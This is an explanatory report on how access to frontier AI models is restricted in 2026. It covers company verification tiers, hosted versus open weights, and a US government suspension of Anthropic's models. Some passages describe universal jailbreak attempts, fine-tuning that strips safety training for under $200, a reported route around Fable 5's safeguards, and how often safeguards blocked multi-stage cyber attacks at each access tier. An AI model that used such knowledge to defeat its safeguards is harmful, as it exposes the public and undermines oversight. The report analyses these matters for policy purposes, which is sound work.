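# Whether access to frontier AI models will stay restricted, and how to make the rules for access open and fair

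## What it means to restrict access to a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies build them, including the American firms Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Since April 2026, the strongest models, or their most dangerous abilities, have often gone first, and sometimes only, to governments and chosen organisations. An access regime is the set of rules and decisions that determine who may use a model, when and on what terms. Companies write some of these rules and governments impose others.

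A customer can have access to one of the strongest AI models and still lack the abilities that the debate over access is about. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable is broadly available, but when a customer asks it to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or to help with most kinds of biology research, a filter intercepts the request and a less capable Anthropic model answers. Organisations that need the stronger model for this work can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

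### The file and the service

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training produces these numbers, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file, some code and enough inference compute (the computing power needed to run a trained model) can use the model.

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) points out that the file containing a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share it, and with a suitable computer they can also run it to do things like finish an essay. A developer can publish the file, which makes the model an open-weight model, or keep it on its own servers and let people send requests through a chat page or an API, which lets one program call another. Shevlane compares server access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Users can use the tool without getting the information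 needed to rebuild or alter it.

Whoever runs the servers can see how people use the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do as a result: monitor use, cap its volume, spot odd patterns, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the protections, and retire the model. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

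None of this works on a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but every existing copy would have kept working.

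Safeguards also work differently in the two settings. They are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a way of getting the model to answer anyway. Hosted models can be jailbroken too. Before it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic offered outsiders a bounty for a universal jailbreak, one that would defeat the protections generally. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none, though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak. It says it aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, which only makes sense where someone is monitoring the traffic.

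Someone who runs a model on their own machine can easily leave off any filters that sit outside it. Refusals that the developer has trained into the weights are slightly harder to remove, but further training (fine-tuning) removes them too. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of the open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse even techniques meant to resist such tampering.

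The most promising way around the problem is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, which left less for a later user to recover. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. Filtering is not yet a general solution. Casper and colleagues report that another team's version was ineffective on gpt-oss, and they leave open whether the method can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

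Server access also has weaknesses. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days in (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Competitors can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice known as distillation. For customers, the developer's power to revoke access is a risk. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, a US government directive led Anthropic to switch off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that someone runs on their own hardware, which is a large part of the appeal of such models outside the United States.

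### Which part, which use, which users

"Open" and "closed" are too crude to describe most of these arrangements. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks an access decision into three choices. The first is which part of the model to offer, such as its weights, code, training data or only its outputs. The second is what kind of use to allow, such as sampling answers, inspecting the model's workings, fine-tuning it or modifying it outright. The third is which groups get access, from the developer's own staff through governments, auditors and industry partners to researchers and the general public.

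In these terms, the public has a right to sample Fable 5.2's outputs, except for high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. An outside evaluator may need to do much more with the same model. The scheme is useful because people often leave one of the three choices unstated. In June 2026, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, noted complaints from security researchers that it was unclear what type of access they had received and how much testing it allowed.

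Kembery and colleagues worried that loose access could let unsafe models spread around the world with no way to retract them. They also worried that tight access could leave valuable uses undeveloped, hold up safety research and concentrate decisions in a few hands. They complained that earlier work had focused on what the public could get and neglected company insiders, auditors and governments. Much of the dispute in 2026 has been about those groups.

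Solaiman (2023) sorted model releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, based mostly on how the developer made the model available. A scale based on who gets access is more informative for the events of 2026.

| Rung | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | The company's own staff | DeepMind's language model Gopher, when the company announced it |
| Developer and government | Officials and government testers, ahead of any customer | The voluntary preview in a US executive order of June 2026 |
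| Chosen partners | Organisations that the developer invites | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Vetted applicants | Organisations that apply and pass checks | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
| The public, with safeguards | Any ordinary customer | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b |

Every model is at first available only to its developer, and outsiders may not know how long this lasts or even that the model exists. A company's use of its own model in-house, including for AI research, is called internal deployment. A rule that delays public release but does not limit internal deployment widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can examine.

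A developer can restrict a model to partners it chooses or to applicants it vets. Invitations depend on whom the developer thinks of, while an application process has criteria that the developer can publish and a rejected applicant can dispute. Trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a stronger model or the same model with fewer refusals, are moving from invitations towards applications. Either arrangement can serve defender-first access, the policy of giving a model to people who protect computer systems or public health before releasing it widely.

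A model can be on two rungs at once, as the Fable and Mythos pair is. It can also move in both directions, as Fable 5 did when it went from general release to no customers in June, and later back. Only the release of open weights is irreversible. The ladder is a simplification. Kembery and colleagues warned that describing access as a single spectrum wrongly suggests that each increase in access adds equally to what people can do. An auditor who may fine-tune a model belongs to a smaller group than the paying public but has deeper access.

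Developers have been trying out different levels of access since February 2019, when OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but withheld the full model for fear of malicious use, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI gave approved users access to its successor, GPT-3, through an API, which Shevlane attributes partly to commerce and partly to worry about mass-produced disinformation. Solaiman found that by the end of 2022 the more powerful language models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed, while the small ones were mostly open. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards when they launched new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic decided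 against general release of Claude Mythos Preview, citing its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a group of defenders under the name Project Glasswing. The grounds for caution were by then far more concrete than OpenAI's fear that people might use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, since Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*.

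### Four things "tightly controlled" can mean

People who predict that frontier AI will be tightly controlled may have any of four quite different situations in mind.

The mildest restriction is delayed release, and GPT-2 is the classic case. OpenAI released the model in four sizes during 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions for bias, use by extremists, how readily people believed the output and how easily software could detect it. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), reported minimal evidence of misuse. That result is hard to interpret, because we would expect it whether the delay had worked or the model had never been very dangerous. Students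 at two universities replicated GPT-2, and one group published its version. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer workable once it had described the model and released the smaller sizes. Other people's progress can therefore shorten the restricted period, which is the time between a model's first use by chosen users and its general release.

Blocks on certain abilities within a public model are different because they need not have an end date. When Fable 5 came out, more than 95% of sessions never triggered a block, so most customers would hardly have noticed, but a biologist would have, because Anthropic diverted most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic admitted that these restrictions were broader than it wanted. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than the previous version and about 40% fewer in biology, according to Anthropic figures reported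 by Help Net Security.

Excluding users by nationality takes little account of what a particular user wants from the model. The directive of 12 June 2026 told Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because complying selectively would have been difficult. As RUSI observed, the episode showed users in allied countries that they could lose a frontier model overnight if the US government wished.

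People most fear that frontier models will be permanently closed to everyone except governments and leading companies. Mythos Preview may have looked like a first step towards that in April, but Anthropic said at the time that it hoped eventually to offer the same level of ability to all its users, once it had strong enough safeguards, and it launched Fable 5 in June.

The forecast differs for each of the four kinds of restriction. A delay lasts roughly as long as rivals need to catch up, or as long as the developer needs to build safeguards. Blocks inside a public model can last for years, though they can cover less as the filters become more precise. Exclusion by nationality depends on one government's decisions and can begin or end within days. Permanent closure would require every capable developer in every country, including those that now publish their weights, to withhold its models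 indefinitely. Evidence for one kind of restriction can count against another. Better safeguards, for example, make lasting blocks more workable but permanent closure less likely, because a company that can block the dangerous part of a model has less reason to withhold the rest.

If at least one of these forms of control persists, the practical question is how to make the emerging rules legible, technically grounded, procedurally fair and less centralising, more than whether to restrict access at all. Rules are legible if outsiders can find out what they are, technically grounded if they follow measured danger rather than rumour or rivalry, and procedurally fair if those whom a company or government refuses can learn why and contest the decision. Reducing centralisation is the hardest of the four, because someone has to decide who gets access. RUSI put much the same challenge to companies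 and governments, asking who sets the access tiers, what published criteria they use, and what people can do if they are excluded.

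## How companies decide who gets their most capable models

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose nearly all the outside users of its strongest model. By December, an independent security researcher with a paid Claude subscription could apply for that model's successor and might get an answer in two days. OpenAI also takes applications, but individuals who pass all its checks still get the ordinary refusals from its newest models. The companies differ because Anthropic mostly uses tiers to control what people may do with a model, while OpenAI also uses them to control which models people get with fewer refusals.

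### From Project Glasswing to an application form

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for all participants' use of Claude Mythos Preview. The aim was to give defenders time to fix flaws before other developers built equally capable models. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine.

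In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, and this time it explained how it chose them. The main test was how much damage hackers could do by breaking into an organisation, though each newcomer also had to meet security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new partners, the news agency AFP reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026), so outsiders could not check how well the choices fitted these criteria.

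Choosing partners one by one could not have gone on for long. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

Companies can reach more defenders by putting the model inside a product. In August, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 in Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests patches. It also started helping security companies build the model into their own tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is highest when users can prompt and steer the model directly. Someone who receives only a list of suggested patches can't ask the model for an exploit.

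Security teams that need to prompt the model themselves apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which used to cover only the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the program into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Organisations can apply, and so can individuals, including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people who earn rewards for reporting flaws).
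- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks, including writing exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people each.
- Specialized Access is for teams of up to 25 who test systems like power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that banks use to pay each other. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

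According to Anthropic's help article *Cyber Verification Program*, all three tiers include Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The current instructions list no nationality requirement, but a foreign power company that wants Specialized Access must still pass a review in which the US government takes part.

Anthropic asks for fairly concrete evidence. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either can instead show that it has been in business for a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. It must also attest to background checks, organisation-controlled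 devices and phishing-resistant logins.

### What the tiers unlock

Since June, Anthropic has changed what separates Fable, the public version of its top model, from Mythos, the restricted version. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says Fable may now look for vulnerabilities in software. Requests to write exploits, run penetration tests (attacks on a system with its owner's permission) or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model.

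The two versions perform almost identically on most work outside security and biology, so customers who do neither would gain very little from the restricted version. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests how well AI agents carry out scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Anthropic also measured what each tier of the Cyber Verification Program allows, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). For each tier, Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model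 completed 34, which is about its success rate without safeguards.

This result comes from only ten challenges on Opus 5.5, not Mythos. It still suggests that Defense Access is much closer to public access than its name might imply, at least for anything that resembles a full attack. It also suggests that the filters add little at the Red Team level, where safety depends on Anthropic approving the right people, on those people keeping their accounts secure, and on monitoring.

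### Applying for OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products, has an access programme called Trusted Access for Cyber with two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for advanced authorised testing. The model refuses fewer security requests from approved users.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI lists the account requirements in its troubleshooting guide and describes the rest of the process in its programme overview.

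1. The applicant needs to be at least 18, to have an eligible paid plan and to be somewhere that OpenAI offers Daybreak, which is not every region.
2. They turn on Advanced Account Security and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. A passkey stored on a phone does not count.
3. They verify their identity. OpenAI does not let them start this step until the account is secure.
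4. They may have to describe their security work and what they want the model for. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".
5. OpenAI approves or refuses the application. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.
6. After approval, nothing changes until the user switches Daybreak on. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they flip a toggle before making a request. A program that uses the API has to name the tier in the request itself. Everything else on the account runs under the ordinary safeguards.

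The account checks are different for companies. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to submit it. After approval, the company chooses which staff and projects may use Daybreak.

Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access, pass it on or build it into a product for customers. Anthropic has a similar rule but allows exceptions. With separate approval, a security firm can use Claude on a client's behalf, provided the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. OpenAI sends firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme.

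The companies also handle customers' data differently. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to accept data retention, except customers who already have an exemption. OpenAI decides separately from Daybreak approval whether a customer gets zero data retention, under which it does not store their prompts. Approval does not entitle customers to this arrangement, but some may already have it.

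### Which OpenAI models each tier covers

Approval for Daybreak does not reduce refusals on every model. The table below shows its effect on different models at the end of November 2026, according to OpenAI.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
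| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
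| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI reduces refusals in its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for Red users. Individuals usually cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI says that some may have it as an exception. An independent researcher can therefore use GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard safeguards, but has to use GPT-6 Sol or an older model for work that those safeguards block.

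Under the exception in the third row, people with Blue access get fewer refusals on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra if their workspace has Red approval. The same person working alone would not get the exception, even for the same task, so the employer's Red approval counts for more here than the checks on the individual.

This exclusion may be only a delay. In mid-November OpenAI was working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users generally. If newer models keep starting at the Red level and moving down later, individuals will get reduced refusals, but always on models that are somewhat out of date.

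Under Anthropic's scheme, the same researcher could apply for Mythos 5.2 straight away, but with Defense Access, which blocked most attempts in the test above. It is hard to say which company gives the researcher more useful help, because that depends on how much Blue permits on the older models, and OpenAI's help articles include no comparable test by tier.

### Biology

OpenAI has a separate family of life sciences models called GPT-Rosalind. The first customers in April 2026 included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI reserved access for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate life sciences research and maintain strong security and governance controls. Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life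 sciences research* (2026) reported that by June, eligible organisations worldwide could apply.

GPT-Rosalind also has two tiers, and again the newest model is in the higher one. Rosalind Discovery supports everyday work like reviewing literature and planning experiments, using a model from the 5.5 generation under stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes how to get access. Organisations apply under a business or enterprise agreement. University laboratories in the United States apply through the head of the lab for a separate plan, which does not include the API. Government and public-health teams that work on preparedness have another route.

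Biologists who only need fewer refusals on OpenAI's general models can use another form. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also cover misconduct policies, controls against insider abuse, and a named person to oversee the programme. Customers must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. A pharmaceutical company will already have most of this in place, but a five-person start-up may have to create it.

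Anthropic took longer to open its strongest model to biologists. In late August it was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, and had just enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government. That programme became the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2. Passing the checks for the cybersecurity programme does not help a biologist, because the biology safeguards stay in place.

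### Criteria, waiting times and refusals

Applicants can find out a lot about what the companies want from them, but much less about what happens if a company rejects them.

| Programme | Published criteria | Decision time | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Lists of acceptable evidence, most detailed for Red Team Access | Target of two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team; none for Specialized | Can reapply after seven days |
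| OpenAI's Daybreak | Exact account rules for individuals; broad factors otherwise | None stated | May get another attempt at verification |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Type of organisation and intended research; few details on what earns each tier | None stated | Follow the decision notice, or ask Support |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | None on the Mythos 5.2 page | None on the Mythos 5.2 page | Nothing on the Mythos 5.2 page |

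Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is the most informative of these, but in early December its Red Team reviews were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Meeting the listed criteria does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic does not promise to explain refusals. It suggests reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence, but this is difficult for applicants who do not know why they were refused.

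OpenAI is more explicit that if someone's account remains ineligible, its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. This is slightly better than in August, when OpenAI said that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals". Keeping the checks secret may help security, because a detailed explanation could help a fraudulent applicant do better next time. That argument is weaker when someone is rejected for something like a missing document or a job outside the programme.

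OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the individuals affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI may well have had good reason to check them again, but they lost access and had to reapply because of its mistake.

Neither company's published instructions for these programmes describe an appeal in which a second reviewer could reverse a refusal, so rejected applicants can only apply again. Both companies do let approved users challenge a single blocked request. In a September letter that the recipient posted online, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting wrongly blocked work, and OpenAI takes similar reports through its support staff.

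The companies also keep broad powers to end access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion", though the same sentence ties this to activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's terms for biology research are broader and let the company take any action it considers necessary for safety, security or the integrity of its business, including suspension without a refund.

### How many got in, and what they found

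Project Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion, if nobody had left. When the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 after that month's suspension, more than 100 American organisations regained access, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*. People can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, Daybreak and GPT-Rosalind, but the companies' instructions for these programmes contain no counts of applicants, approvals or refusals, so readers can't tell from them whether most legitimate applicants succeed.

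Anthropic has published more about results. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, according to ETV Bharat. More than 33,000 were of high or critical severity. The partners' total comes from a survey that produced 33 reports and covered only some partners, and Anthropic believes the true total is higher. The total is also rough because the organisations sorted their findings differently.

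These are large numbers, and I would expect some of the flaws to have been serious trouble in the wrong hands.

These figures count discoveries, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A better measure of the head start would be how many important flaws the partners fixed before attackers had a comparable model. It would also help to know how many of those flaws a public model could have found. OpenAI's Daybreak instructions include no results for defenders.

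### Commercial motives

Both companies make money from the models they restrict. Anthropic offers its cybersecurity programme only to paying customers, and OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan. Glasswing's free credits were for a research preview, after which Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

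Prices have since fallen by two-thirds. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June at $10 and $50, and Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. A company restricting access mainly to keep prices high would probably not have cut them this much while letting in more customers.

Publicity is a more plausible motive. When Glasswing began, some critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the threat to get attention, and the June expansion came a day after the company announced it had filed confidentially to go public. But AFP also reported that companies that tested Mythos had since vouched for its abilities, and a real danger can also bring good publicity.

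The same measure often serves both safety and business interests. Fable 5.1 came with stronger protections against distillation by competitors. Anthropic justifies these protections by saying that the copied abilities could end up in a model without safeguards, but they also protect its product from cheaper imitations. Glasswing's first partners included cloud companies that sell access to Claude and security firms with competitors outside the programme, so early access may have given them a commercial advantage as well as a defensive one.

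The conflict of interest is sharpest in biology. Anthropic has built a laboratory and intends to run its own drug programmes, starting with early research in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive, according to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story in Business Standard. A spokesperson said that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Even so, Anthropic helps to decide which outside scientists may use Mythos for research in a field it is entering itself. The risk of weapons may entirely justify its biology restrictions, but a drug start-up that was refused access would have an obvious reason to ask for the criteria.

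## How the US government came to influence who gets access

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves chose the first outside users of their strongest cybersecurity models. By mid-July, officials were reportedly approving both companies' lists, although Congress had passed no law on the subject. President Trump had signed an order asking developers to cooperate, and the Commerce Department had used export controls to make one developer withdraw two models. The withdrawal gave other developers good reason to take further government requests seriously.

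### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed weeks of argument inside the administration about how strict the order should be. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model. The industry and some of Trump's advisers objected. The final version cut this to "up to" 30 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, called the change "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases.

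Trump gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary process with three parts.

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides this after consulting other officials, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
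3. The developer and the government work together to select those trusted partners, the organisations that will use the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so a developer that went through the whole process could easily spend more than a month between showing a model to officials and selling it to the public.

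The designation also depends only on hacking ability. Being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered frontier model. Sacks expected the category to be narrow even within cybersecurity, covering a leap like Mythos but not each new version of an existing model. The order itself sets no threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks.

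Trump also wanted some organisations to get these models sooner. He told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. In a memorandum three days later, he directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

Since then, people have argued most about a disclaimer that nothing in the section on frontier models shall be construed to authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The disclaimer stops officials from citing that section as authority for a licensing scheme, but another clause leaves intact whatever powers agencies already have by law. Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

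The order also shifted influence within the government towards the security agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit in the Commerce Department, had been the main federal body testing models before release, and it published some of its findings. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. In the disputes that followed, the public learned of CAISI's conclusions mostly from the companies or unnamed sources.

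### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had warned the company that they would treat the launch as a first trial of Trump's order, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

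Amazon researchers then reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it. After several phone calls, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The company immediately needed a licence to let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

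Commerce had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, described this use of the letter as unprecedented, and whether the department had the power to do it is disputed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the action had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

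Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he did not set out the evidence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, went further, saying he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received no specific details of the concern.

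The directive also covered foreigners living in the United States, so blocking traffic from abroad would not have been enough. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' citizenship in real time, it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### Two accounts of how serious it was

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what the reported method let people do and about how the company responded when officials called.

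Officials told FOX Business that the workaround gave Fable 5 users the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's first concerns. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after the administration had spent hours begging the company to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

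A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business almost the opposite. The source said that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix a problem. According to the source, officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic also argued that there was little to fix. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known software flaws. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic ran the same cases on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

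Many outside experts sided with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and the number of signatories later passed 100. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry thought the action had a factual basis. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but it is the only source for that claim.

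Anthropic's account is better supported on the technical question. The company said which models it had compared and what they produced, so others could try to reproduce the results, while the government disclosed no specific threat. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, but he did not describe that evaluation. The charge of recklessness is harder to judge because it depends on private phone calls that the two sides remember differently.

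The administration had also clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year, when the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This gives some reason to suspect a grudge, but the administration soon asked OpenAI for restraint as well.

### How access came back

The more dangerous model, Mythos 5, returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to organisations listed in an annex to his letter, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. This order makes more sense if officials cared mainly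 about knowing who the users were than if the model's abilities were the problem.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Lutnick wrote in the final letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. He kept the option of reimposing a licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

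Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments.

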